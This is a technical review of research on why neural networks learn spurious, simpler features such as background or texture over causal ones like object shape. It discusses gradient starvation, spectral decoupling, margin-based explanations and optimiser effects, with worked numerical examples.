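| Availability | Yes if the experimenter sets it, no if someone infers it from the network's preference |

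Because linear separability is a property of the data, Morwani and colleagues avoid the problem in their theorem, but not in their experiments on photographs. They found that a network trained on Waterbirds uses few directions, but this does not establish that those directions represent the water, or that the water was simpler than the bird.

Measures of simplicity that don't depend on what networks learn are hard to apply to photographs. For example, it is hard to count the linear pieces needed to recognise a truck from raw pixels. A more practical method is to train one network on data in which only shape predicts the label, train an identical one on data in which only colour does, and compare how many examples or training steps each needs. This still defines simplicity through learning, but the features never compete, so it leaves open which one a network will use when both are present.

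Researchers can also measure a feature's simplicity before any training by fitting only a linear readout on top of a network with random weights. If the readout can predict an object's colour, colour is already partly decodable from the untrained network. Shah and colleagues cite work by Hermann and Lampinen (2020) on colour, shape and texture, in which standard training increased reliance on task-relevant features that were already partly decodable in this way. This measure also avoids the circularity, but its ranking of features applies only to the architecture tested.

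### Texture and shape

The best-known evidence that networks avoid shape comes from Geirhos, Bethge and colleagues (2019). As Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) describes it, they made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's silhouette filled with an elephant's cracked grey skin. They showed hundreds of these to people and to four image classifiers. People nearly always named the shape, while the classifiers tended to go by texture and labelled the cat an elephant.

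This result shows a preference for texture, but it doesn't establish why. A classifier might prefer texture because it is easier to learn, or because it predicted the class more reliably in the training photographs, where elephants always come with elephant skin. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) tested difficulty more directly by training networks on images with conflicting shapes and textures. The networks learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. If that holds generally, simplicity is a poor explanation for texture bias, and the cause must be something else in the data or the training.

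Researchers also disagree about whether the preference exists. *New Study Challenges Long-Held Assumption About How AI “Sees” Images*, a page from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, describes a paper by Burgert, Stoll and colleagues whose title states that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet "are not biased towards texture". Burgert and colleagues object that a hybrid image forces a choice between two cues, and that this choice is a poor measure of how much a network relies on either. They instead suppress one cue at a time, and conclude that these networks rely mostly on local shape.

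Local shape means parts of an outline, such as the curve of an ear, as opposed to the arrangement of the whole. Much of the conflict in the earlier literature also depends on this distinction. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, found that networks trained on ordinary photographs became sensitive to very small differences in shape and predicted many human judgments about shape. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, found that a trained network couldn't recognise glass figurines or outline drawings, though it did recognise some silhouettes. Rearranging the parts of a silhouette confused people, but the network mostly gave the same labels as before. Small changes to the contour that kept the overall shape made the network fail, but people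 could still recognise the objects. The two papers' findings are both plausible if networks learn pieces of contour well and the overall arrangement badly.

The most recent large comparison is a study that Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published in *iScience* in September 2026. According to a Swiss newspaper report, Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they tested people and more than 200 networks of many designs on altered versions of 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some versions were black silhouettes, some showed only a texture, such as fur, with no recognisable outline, and others filled the picture with many small objects, which preserved their inner details but destroyed the usual outline. No network matched the human pattern across all conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette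 could identify the object.

The study tested so many networks that this weakness can't be peculiar to the four that Geirhos and colleagues tested in 2019. But it compares networks with people, whereas the second premise compares two features for the same network. Solid black silhouettes are also rare in ordinary photographs. A network may fail on them because it never had to identify an object without inner detail during training, even if it used outlines to identify every car in its training set.

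*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* tested five top-performing networks and people on hybrid images with only an external contour and a conflicting texture. The networks identified the shape correctly in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%, while people identified the shape in 87% and the texture in 56%. The paper describes the networks as considerably more texture-biased than people, with a texture bias of 44%. That figure is the texture share of the networks' correct answers (27 out of 62), so they recognised the shape slightly more often than the texture. The human figures are not directly comparable, because the researchers told people which cue to judge. The networks did worse than people on both cues, and the gap was larger for shape.

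A better test of global shape keeps the local detail constant. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) uses pairs of images made from the same patches, arranged to look like a different object in each. A network scores only if it classifies both images correctly, so with nine categories, guessing succeeds about once in 81 attempts. Scores varied widely across the 86 networks. The best, including DINOv2 and EVA-CLIP, were transformers trained on unlabelled images or on images paired with text. The difficulty of global shape therefore depends on the network and how it was trained, not just on the images.

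Doshi (2025) similarly found that standard convolutional networks trained to recognise objects did not join aligned edges into contours, but learned to do so after further training on joining them. Recognising objects in photographs had not required this ability. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, instead attributes texture bias to the architecture of purely feed-forward convolutional networks and argues that more data would not fix the bias.

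### Colour, scenes and small objects

On this evidence, the overall arrangement of an object is harder for many networks than its local details. This only partly supports the second premise, because local details are often causal too, or at least parts of the object. A network that finds cars by their wheels and headlights isn't using all of their shape, but it isn't relying on the road either. This shortcut does no harm in a new country if the wheels look the same. Texture is also a poor proxy for background, because a cat's fur doesn't change when the cat moves from a sofa to a lawn.

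None of these studies measures whether a road is easier to learn than a car, or whether the white of a truck is easier to learn than its outline. There is a good argument that the white is easier, since a single brightness threshold detects it, while the outline changes as the truck turns. The argument is weaker for scenes. A uniform grey area below a car is about as simple as a colour, but a harbour with cranes, containers and water may be more complex than the trucks in it. A researcher could test this on Waterbirds by training two identical networks, one to predict the background and one to predict the bird, with land and water equally common behind both kinds of bird. If the first network needed far fewer examples, the background would be the simpler feature in that dataset.

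The size of the object also matters. When a truck shrinks from 200 pixels across to 10, its pixel count falls from 40,000 to 100. Its average colour hardly changes, but most of its outline disappears. Shape becomes harder to learn and less predictive of the label, so, as in fog, a detector may rely more on colour or the road even if it has no bias toward simple features.

For some classes, the causal feature is the simpler one. A single colour threshold is nearly enough to tell red traffic lights from green ones. A junction's layout might also predict the colour in a particular set of recordings, for example if the camera car usually stopped at one crossing and drove straight through another. Recognising the crossing, the non-causal feature, would be more complicated than detecting the colour by almost any of these measures.

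## How learning one feature stops the learning of another

In Shah and colleagues' slab experiments, gradient descent learned only the simplest feature, as the third premise of the argument implies. The usual explanation is gradient starvation, in which a feature loses its training signal once another feature gives the right answer.

### The error that all features share

With only two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a model needs just one logit f, which is positive for the first class and negative for the second. The margin m = y × f is positive when the model is right, and it grows with the model's confidence. The cross-entropy loss for two classes, also called the logistic loss, is

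L = log(1 + e^(−m))

If the margin rises a little, the loss falls at the rate

q = 1/(1 + e^m)

which is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong class. In a linear model, f is the sum of each feature x_j times its weight w_j, so a single example changes the weight w_j by

step size × q × y × x_j

The product y × x_j is positive when the feature points to the right class. The factor q is the shared error term from the earlier car logit example. It falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0, as in an untrained model, to 0.018 at a margin of 4.

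### Two perfect features of unequal strength

Suppose a linear model has two features that always point to the right class, one with a strength of 3 and the other with a strength of 1, so y × x is (3, 1) in every training example. The features differ only in size. They are equally accurate, and they are equally simple by Shah's measure because each needs only a single cut-off.

If training starts with both weights at zero, every update is a multiple of (3, 1), so the weights keep a ratio of 3 to 1. When the margin reaches 4, the weights are 1.2 and 0.4. The strong feature contributes 3 × 1.2 = 3.6 to the margin and the weak one contributes 1 × 0.4 = 0.4. The contributions differ by a factor of 9 because the larger feature gains a larger weight, and that weight then multiplies a larger number. Without the strong feature, the weak one would need a weight of 4 to reach the same margin.

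If the strong feature reverses in a new domain, the margin becomes −3.6 + 0.4 = −3.2, and the model gives the right class a probability of about 4%. A model trained to the original margin of 4.0 on the weak feature alone would still give that class 98%.

Longer training hardly helps. The weak feature's weight keeps rising because q never reaches zero, but with a step size of 1, the feature's contribution takes about 2,200 steps to grow from 0.4 to 1, and by then the strong feature contributes 9.

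### What counterexamples do

A counterexample is a training example on which the spurious correlation points to the wrong label, such as a car on a lawn when most cars are on roads. Suppose the strong feature points to the wrong label in 10% of the training examples, while the weak one is always right. The first step is again of size 1 and averaged over all examples. It gives the strong feature a weight of 0.5 × (0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3) = 1.2 and the weak one a weight of 0.5. The margin is then 4.1 on the ordinary examples and −3.1 on the counterexamples.

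At this point q is 0.016 for an ordinary example and 0.96 for a counterexample. The counterexamples make up a tenth of the data, but they account for 87% of the remaining error. The next step therefore lowers the weight of the strong feature and raises that of the weak one:

| Step | Strong weight | Weak weight | Margin, ordinary examples | Margin, counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 4.1 | −3.1 |
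| 2 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 3.5 | −2.3 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 2.7 | −0.8 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 1.53 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

After ten steps, the model classifies the counterexamples correctly. Without counterexamples, ten steps of the same size would have brought the weak feature's weight to only 0.55. With further training, the strong feature's weight settles at about 0.37, where the errors on the two groups balance.

Counterexamples that appear only in the new domain come too late, because training is over. Counterexamples added late in training can still help, since a confident mistake has a q close to 1. The problem is harder when the network finds another way to fit them. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar model, in which the spurious feature agrees with the label in 90% of training examples and is scaled up fivefold. The paper illustrates this with cows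 on grass and camels on sand. When the examples contain no other information, the model learns the background first and then shifts to the animal, as in the table.

The result changes when each example also contains its own random noise, like the irrelevant details of a photograph. The model can use this noise to memorise the few cows on sand. Their loss falls to zero and their q falls with it, so training no longer pushes the model to learn the animal. Bayat and colleagues prove for linear models that, with enough noise dimensions and a large enough spurious feature, the trained model gets every training example right but follows the background on nearly all new ones. The networks that Shah and colleagues trained on a slightly noisy linear feature probably memorised exceptions in a similar way. A handful of images of cars on lawns may therefore do little to make a large network learn what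 a car looks like if it can memorise those images.

### The theory of gradient starvation

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) defines the idea formally. It begins with points in a plane that form two interlocking half-moons, one for each class. When no straight line can separate the half-moons, a small network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When a slight shift opens a gap of 0.1 between the classes, the network learns a boundary that uses only the horizontal coordinate and lies very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

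Their theory is about extremely wide networks. The weights of such a network barely move during training, so its outputs are almost a linear function of the weights:

ŷ = Φθ

Here ŷ lists the logits for all training examples, θ lists the weights, and each entry of the matrix Φ is the rate at which one weight changes the logit of one example. Multiplying each row by its label, +1 or −1, and taking the singular value decomposition gives

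YΦ = U S Vᵀ

In this theory, a feature is a row of Vᵀ, which is a direction in the space of the network's parameters. Its strength s is the matching singular value in S. The matching column of U holds the feature's weight in each example, and these weights are all positive if the feature always points to the right class. The response z measures how much the trained network uses the feature.

Feature i starves feature j if

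dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0

where the star marks the end of training. In other words, making feature i stronger causes the trained network to use feature j less. (The definition as printed has z_i in place of z_j, but the explanation and the theorem that follow show that z_j is meant.)

The main theorem, Theorem 2, covers a network in this wide regime with two classes and two features, one stronger than the other. Each feature belongs mainly to one example or block of examples and is present to a small degree δ in the other. Under these conditions, the stronger feature starves the weaker one. The proof tracks q for each example. Strengthening the stronger feature lowers q for the examples that the weaker one mainly explains, because the stronger feature also helps slightly with those examples. The weaker feature then loses part of its training signal. If δ is zero, the features don't interact and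 there is no starvation.

*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that Pezeshki and colleagues do not explicitly show gradients shrinking during training. Their theorem compares the end points of training runs with different feature strengths. The worked example does show this shrinking, but only in a linear model.

The features in the theorem also don't have to match properties of an image. In the worked example without counterexamples, every row of the matrix is (3, 1), so the decomposition gives only one feature with nonzero strength, a mixture of the strong and weak cues. The theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to two cues that always occur together in the same proportions, even though this is when the weak cue is least likely to be learned separately.

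A feature's strength is also different from its simplicity. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* equates a strong feature with a simple one in Shah's sense, but the two features in the worked example have the same number of linear pieces and very different strengths. Starvation favours whichever feature lowers the loss fastest, so it explains simplicity bias only if simple features are usually the strong ones.

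### Spectral decoupling

To counter starvation, Pezeshki and colleagues propose spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared logits. The loss for one example becomes

log(1 + e^(−m)) + (λ/2) f²

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Very confident predictions are now costly, so raising a low margin lowers the total loss more than raising a high one. In the theory for wide networks, this penalty cancels the feature strengths from the equations, and each example's q changes independently of the others.

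In the worked example with 10% counterexamples, training with ordinary weight decay and a λ of 0.1 ends with the strong feature contributing 1.31 and the weak one 1.20. The margin on the counterexamples is −0.11, so the model still gets them wrong. If the penalty is on the logits instead, the best margin is about 1.6 for every example. The only pair of weights that achieves this on both groups is 0 for the strong feature and 1.6 for the weak one.

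For a linear model at least, the penalty can rebalance two features only if some training examples separate them. Without such counterexamples, the penalty stops the margin from growing, but every update is still a multiple of (3, 1), and the strong feature still contributes nine times as much as the weak one.

The best-known test of spectral decoupling uses the coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues, where the link between colour and label reverses in the test images. Ordinary training reached 23.7% accuracy on these images and spectral decoupling reached 68.4%, out of a possible 75%. Invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky and colleagues designed for this problem, reached 67.1%, but unlike spectral decoupling, it requires each training image to be labelled with which of the two training sets it comes from.

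However, Pezeshki and colleagues chose the settings of every method by its accuracy on the test images. They say that this is not valid in general and treat the result only as a probe. The network with spectral decoupling scored 70.0% on the training images, while colour alone would have given about 85%, so anyone choosing settings by accuracy on the training domain would have rejected it. Encouragingly, they also report that the best time to switch on the penalty, step 450, was when ordinary overfitting began, which someone could detect without the test images.

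They then tested what the networks had learned on blank images that kept only the colour. With the colours reversed as in the test set, the ordinary network and the one with spectral decoupling both scored 9.4%, so both had learned the colour and followed it nearly every time. But the ordinary network gave these wrong answers with almost complete confidence, while the network with spectral decoupling had much less confidence in them. When the digit was also present, its shape could outweigh the colour in the network with spectral decoupling, which scored 67.2%, compared with 23.9% for the ordinary network.

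Pezeshki and colleagues therefore don't regard learning the colour as the problem. They compare the training data to a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. There is no harm in a network using the arrows, but it should also learn chess, since the book contains the information it needs to do so. On this view, a detector may learn that cars are found on roads as long as it also learns what cars look like.

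Their other main test uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to tell blond hair from dark hair. Hair colour correlates with gender in the training data, where only 0.85% of images show blond men. A model trained in the ordinary way classified 94.6% of test images correctly, but only 40.4% of those in the worst group, the blond men. A version of spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy to 91.6%.

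This version pulls the logits toward a target value instead of zero. It has four settings, a penalty and a target for each class. The researchers chose them to maximise accuracy on the worst-performing group, which requires knowing what the groups are. The right penalty also varies widely between datasets. *Are Bias Mitigation Techniques for Deep Learning Effective?* (2021), a comparison of methods, used a coefficient of 10 on CelebA and 0.001 on a set of digits with several artificial biases. Researchers have since added spectral decoupling to an object detector.

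### How complexity and correlation affect learning speed

The worked example varies a feature's size, whereas *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) varies its complexity. Each input is a string of +1s and −1s. The core feature, which stands in for a causal feature, is computed from one set of positions and determines the label. The spurious feature is computed from another set and agrees with the label in a chosen share of examples. In one series of experiments, both features are parities, meaning products of several entries. The core feature might be the product of ten entries and the spurious feature the product of four. All entries have the same magnitude, so neither feature has an advantage in scale.

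Simpler spurious features and stronger correlations both delayed the learning of the core feature. Even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core one slowed this learning. Correlation strength made little difference up to a threshold, beyond which training time rose steeply. But when the spurious feature agreed with the label in 99% of examples, the network still eventually learned the core feature perfectly.

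A short calculation by Qiu and colleagues helps to explain this. Suppose the network has already learned the spurious feature, which agrees with the label in a share r of examples, and is exactly as confident in it as it should be. Then q is 1 − r where the feature is right and r where it is wrong. The average over all examples is

r(1 − r) + (1 − r)r = 2r(1 − r)

An untrained network has an average q of 0.5. Dividing by this gives 4r(1 − r), the share of the original gradient that is left for the core feature:

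| Share of counterexamples | Gradient left for the core feature |
|---|---|
| 10% | 36% |
| 1% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% |
| none | 0% |

Half of the core feature's remaining gradient always comes from the counterexamples, however few there are. If 1% of examples are counterexamples, each one contributes 99 times as much as an ordinary example, and the gradient is about 25 times smaller than it would be without the spurious correlation. This greatly delays learning the core feature but does not prevent it.

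These networks were trained on new data at every step, so they could not memorise the counterexamples in the way Bayat and colleagues describe. When Qiu and colleagues limited the amount of data, networks that learned the core feature more slowly also performed worse at the end of training. They also found that networks kept the spurious feature after learning the core one, with the two features largely in separate groups of neurons. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data reduced the weight of the spurious group. So a network that fails on counterexamples may have learned the core feature but given it too little weight.

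*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2024) begins its analysis with the first steps of training a network with one hidden layer and squared-error loss. Each input is the sum of a core feature, a spurious feature and noise. Early in training, each feature contributes to the output in proportion to its squared size times a measure of its link with the class. For the core feature, this measure is the class's share of all examples. For the spurious feature, it is the number of examples in this class that have the feature, minus the number in the other class that have it, all divided by the total number of examples.

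In a dataset of 500 cows and 500 camels, 450 of the cows and 50 of the camels have grass behind them. The measure is 0.5 for the cow and (450 − 50)/1,000 = 0.4 for the grass, so the grass contributes more in the early steps only if its squared size is more than 1.25 times that of the cow. When the spurious feature is strong enough, the network's outputs for cows on grass and cows on sand soon diverge, as the margins of 4.1 and −3.1 did after one step in the worked example.

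A second theorem by Yang and colleagues applies slightly later in training and assumes that counterexamples are very rare. They define a feature's noise-to-signal ratio as its variation divided by its size. The core feature then contributes at most about √2 times the spurious feature's ratio divided by the core feature's ratio. If the background's ratio is a tenth of the animal's, the animal contributes at most about 0.14 to an output that should be 1.

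Yang and colleagues call the feature with the lower ratio simpler, but it is also the less noisy measurement. Ordinary least squares would also give it more weight, as it did the more accurate non-causal quantity in Arjovsky and colleagues' example. This theorem is therefore weaker evidence for simplicity bias than the parity experiments, where the core feature always predicted the label correctly and the network still learned the less accurate feature first.

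Yang and colleagues' method, Spare, sorts the examples of each class into clusters by the network's early outputs and then trains on small clusters more often. On a set of coloured digits where 99.5% of training images had the usual colour for their class, it raised accuracy on the worst group from 0% to 83.0%. They also applied it to photographs from ImageNet and found that a network had linked green leaves with insects and mistook many frogs for insects. Training with Spare raised accuracy on frogs in the unusual group from 80.8% to 92.3%. This is good evidence that the network picked up the leaves early and kept relying on them, but they did not measure whether leaves are simpler than insects.

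Qiu and colleagues object that such methods need the network to learn the spurious feature clearly before the core one. They tested Spare and a similar method on features built up in steps, where learning the early steps helps with the later ones. Networks learned the core and spurious features at the same time. The groups that the methods identified overlapped poorly with the real counterexamples, and training more often on those groups did not improve worst-group accuracy. The same happened with pairs of images that the researchers had made harder than the usual benchmark. Early separation may therefore occur partly because benchmarks use very easy spurious features.

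### Learning in stages

Networks often learn in stages, with the loss staying flat for a while and then dropping suddenly. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, attribute this to saddle points, which are settings of the weights where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. A network that starts with very small weights begins near a saddle point. It stays there for a while, escapes by starting to use one more unit (a neuron, convolution filter or attention head, depending on the network), and then approaches the next saddle point. A network with ReLU units computes a function made of straight pieces, so the number of bends in that function grows over time. This notion of simplicity is close to Shah's count of linear pieces.

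In a two-layer linear network, the stages arise because weights grow exponentially at first, at a rate set by the strength of each feature. Suppose two features have strengths of 3 and 1, and their weights both start at 0.001. By the time the strong feature's weight has grown a thousandfold, to 1, the weak feature's weight has grown only tenfold, to 0.01. The ratio between the weights is then 100 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 in the single-layer model. A second layer can therefore greatly widen the gap even before the error starts to shrink.

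This theory explains the order in which a network learns the features it needs, but it doesn't by itself explain why a network would never learn a second cue to an answer it already gets right. Gradient starvation addresses that question. A linear network with only one output has no sequence of stages, because a single unit can compute everything the network can.

Zhang and colleagues also find that larger random starting weights shorten the flat periods, and that in linear networks the separate stages disappear if all features are equally strong. They analyze the dynamics only for two-layer networks with squared-error loss, though they observed similar stages in many deeper networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) extends the theory to deep ReLU networks, but only for the escape from the first saddle.

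The choice of optimiser also affects when a network learns each feature. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compare ordinary gradient descent with Muon, a newer optimiser that rescales each update so that all its directions have the same size. In theory, gradient descent learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest, whereas a simplified form of Muon learns them all at the same speed. They tested this on handwritten digits with one extra pixel whose position also indicated the label. Muon began to use the pixel earlier than stochastic gradient descent, which relied on the digit for much longer.

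One pixel in a fixed position is about as simple as a feature can be, whether simplicity is measured by the number of linear pieces or by description length. But the pixel was faint compared with the whole digit, and gradient descent learned the digit first. When Dragutinović and colleagues made the pixel brighter, gradient descent learned the pixel first, which hurt the network, and Muon became the better choice. Learning the strongest feature first therefore protected the network only when that feature was the causal one. The comparison measures each optimiser at the point in training when it does best on images without the pixel, so it assumes that someone knows when to stop training.

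*From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) adds that Muon learns features in parallel only when each step uses the whole training set. With small batches, the gradient varies randomly from batch to batch. When the gradient is small compared with this noise, Muon's average update becomes roughly proportional to the ordinary gradient, and Muon goes back to learning one feature at a time. The paper derives this for deep linear models, so it is still unclear how far the result holds for networks that process images.

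## Whether gradient descent is the cause

The third premise is that networks use the simpler feature because of gradient descent. But a trained network also depends on its data, loss function, architecture, size and training settings, and researchers have proposed each of these as the real cause. If one of these proposals is right, a network could rely on the road without any general preference for simple features.

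### Skews in the data

It is easy to explain why a classifier uses a spurious feature that adds information, as X₂ did in Arjovsky and colleagues' regression example. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies a case that is harder to explain. The causal feature predicts every label, a linear boundary is enough to use it, and the spurious feature matches the label only most of the time.

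In the simplest version, the causal feature equals the label, +1 or −1, and the spurious feature is also +1 or −1 but matches the label in only 90% of examples. If a linear classifier can separate the classes, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss slowly approaches the max-margin classifier. Of all the classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1, this is the one with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Here it has a weight of 1 on the causal feature and 0 on the spurious one, however strong the correlation. Any weight on the spurious feature would lower the margin on the counterexamples, so the causal weight would have to rise to compensate.

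The result changes if some objects are harder to recognise than others. Suppose the causal feature has a strength of 1 in most examples but only 0.2 in the hardest, perhaps because the animal is far away. Hard examples are rare, so they appear among the many ordinary examples but not among the few counterexamples. A classifier that used only the causal feature would need a weight of 5 to reach a margin of 1 on the hard examples. The max-margin classifier instead has a weight of 1.67 on the causal feature and 0.67 on the spurious one, which gives a norm of only 1.8. If the correlation reverses, its margin on a hard example is 0.2 × 1.67 − 0.67 = −0.33, so it misclassifies the example.

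Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. They compare the norm that a purely causal classifier needs for the counterexamples alone with the norm it needs for all examples. If r is the ratio of the two, and the spurious feature has size 1, its weight w in the max-margin classifier satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

In the example, r is 1/5, the bounds are 0.11 and 4, and w is 0.67. As counterexamples become rarer, r falls toward 0 and the lower bound rises toward 1. If the counterexamples are as hard as the other examples, r is 1 and the classifier does not use the spurious feature.

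The explanation requires the norm to grow with the number of examples, and Nagarajan and colleagues confirmed that it does on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also added a coloured line to CIFAR-10 photographs, and its colour was correlated with the class only in training. A ResNet, a common convolutional network, lost at least 10 percentage points of accuracy in the test.

A second effect, the statistical skew, arises because training stops before gradient descent reaches the max-margin classifier. In the original example without hard cases, suppose the steps are very small and the loss is e^(−m), where m is the margin, which behaves like cross-entropy when margins are large. After training for time t, the margin is ln(1 + 1.8t) on ordinary examples and ln(1 + 0.2t) on counterexamples. The causal weight is half the sum of these margins, and the spurious weight is half their difference. The weights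 are 4.1 and 1.1 at t = 100, and 8.7 and 1.1 at t = 10,000, so a hundred times more training only halves the relative weight of the spurious feature. If the correlation reverses and the causal feature has a strength of 0.2, the classifier is wrong at t = 100 but right at t = 10,000.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each training image, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one with a feature that contradicted it. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the contradicting ones ten to one. Duplicating images adds no harder examples, so it can't create a geometric skew. Networks trained on the duplicated data still relied more on the spurious feature, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

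These results show that a model can favor a spurious feature over the causal one even when the spurious feature needs at least as many linear pieces. They don't rule out gradient descent as a cause, because the statistical skew comes from how slowly it corrects its early steps. Simplicity bias could also still explain the results if complexity is measured by the norm a feature requires, since hard examples increase that norm for the causal feature.

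### The preference for large margins

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, attribute the problem to the max-margin preference itself. Their main example has 300 input features. One is a causal feature that always equals the label, one is a shortcut that is ten times larger and matches the label 90% of the time, and the other 298 are random noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. The model correctly classified every training example but fewer than 40% of the test examples.

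The model fitted the counterexamples by using their noise, as in Bayat and colleagues' analysis of memorisation. A smaller example shows why the max-margin preference favours this. Suppose there are four counterexamples, each with a private detail of size 10 that appears in no other image. Using the causal feature alone takes a weight of 1. The max-margin classifier gets 0.85 of its margin on ordinary examples from the shortcut and 0.15 from the causal feature, and it uses the private details to classify the four counterexamples correctly. Its norm is only 0.38, because the shortcut and the private details are large features and need only small weights. On a new counterexample, whose private detail was not in the training data, the margin is 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.7.

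Puli and colleagues prove that the shortcut outweighs the causal feature if the counterexamples are few enough, the shortcut is large enough and there are enough noise inputs. They also prove that a linear model with fewer weights than training examples must use only the causal feature if it gives every example exactly the same margin. They therefore propose losses that fall until the margin reaches a target and then rise. One of these is spectral decoupling, the penalty on squared logits that Pezeshki and colleagues derived from gradient starvation.

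They tested the losses on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, a set of online comments in which toxicity correlates with mentions of demographic groups. The table gives accuracy on the worst group:

| Training loss | Settings chosen using | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | group labels | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| Spectral decoupling | group labels | 81.4% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
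| Cross-entropy | class labels only | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | class labels only | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |

The gains are large, though each figure averages only two runs. They don't establish the mechanism, because the penalty should also help if gradient starvation is the cause. Puli and colleagues object that an assumption behind the gradient starvation theory fails in their linear example, where the penalty works anyway. They also argue that simplicity bias can't explain the example, because the shortcut and the causal feature are both linear. This is a good argument if simplicity means having few linear pieces, but a feature that is ten times larger is also more available, in Hermann and colleagues' sense.

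The margin explanation also may not apply to real networks. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) trained new last layers on top of existing networks. These layers approached the max-margin solution extremely slowly, and the smallest margin in the training data poorly predicted accuracy on each group.

### Simple functions without gradient descent

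If networks computed simple functions before any training, gradient descent could not be the only source of the bias. Valle-Pérez and colleagues argued that untrained networks are biased toward rules with short descriptions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) tested several architectures for a bias toward simple functions before training. They drew weights at random and measured the complexity of the resulting functions by frequency, the order of the polynomials needed to describe them, and compressibility. The three measures agreed closely.

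The result depended on the activation function, which each unit applies to its input. With ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, almost all the random networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth and weight size. With sine or tanh, complexity rose steeply as depth and weight size increased. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lowered complexity. Layer width had no effect.

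Chiang and colleagues searched for networks without using gradients and found that networks with random weights that happened to fit the training data also did well on new data. Teney and colleagues could reproduce this with a different loss, but not with an architecture they had designed to have no preference for low frequencies, so the architecture mattered more than the loss.

A simple function could still use either the road or the car, so Teney and colleagues also tested a case with two competing features. They placed a band of colour next to handwritten digits and trained networks to predict a number that matched both the digit and the intensity of the colour. They could make an architecture prefer simpler or more complex functions by scaling the input to the activation function. Networks that preferred simple functions relied on the colour. Accuracy on the digit was highest at an intermediate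 setting. Gradient descent trained all these networks, so it can't account for the difference between them.

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) learned the activation function. They used a ten-class version of Shah and colleagues' paired digits and photographs. A ReLU network used only the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. An activation function optimised for the photograph made the network rely more on the photograph. However, choosing this function required validation images in which the digit was uninformative, and with enough further training the network went back to relying mainly on the digit. The feature a network relies on can therefore depend on both its architecture and how long it is trained.

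### Memorised counterexamples and the learning rate

Sagawa and colleagues (2020) argued that making a network larger can increase its reliance on spurious features, because a large network can memorise the counterexamples instead of learning the causal feature. This fits the finding that width does not change how simple a random network is, since extra units would let the network memorise more without changing its preference for simple functions. But a model doesn't have to be large to rely on a spurious feature. Puli and colleagues' linear model had fewer weights than training examples and still followed the shortcut.

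The effect of size also depends on the learning rate, which is the size of each gradient step. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained networks at many learning rates, usually until they classified every training image correctly. Larger rates generally made the networks more robust, up to the point where training broke down. The paper's supplement gives the lowest and highest test accuracy across the learning rates. For the first three datasets, the spurious feature carries no information in the test images, and for CelebA the figure is accuracy on the worst group:

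| Dataset | Causal feature | Spurious feature | Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | digit shape | colour | ResNet18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Colored MNIST | digit shape | colour | ResNet50 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Double MNIST | dim digit | bright digit | ResNet18 | 85.4% | 95.6% |
| Double MNIST | dim digit | bright digit | ResNet50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | photograph | digit | ResNet18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
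| CelebA | hair colour | gender | Swin Transformer | 40.9% | 48.2% |

On Double MNIST, ResNet50 did much worse than the smaller ResNet18 at its worst learning rate and equally well at its best. Its size made it more sensitive to a bad learning rate but did not force it to rely on the brighter digit. Changing the learning rate does not always help, since a fully connected network on MNIST-CIFAR stayed between 35.2% and 35.4%.

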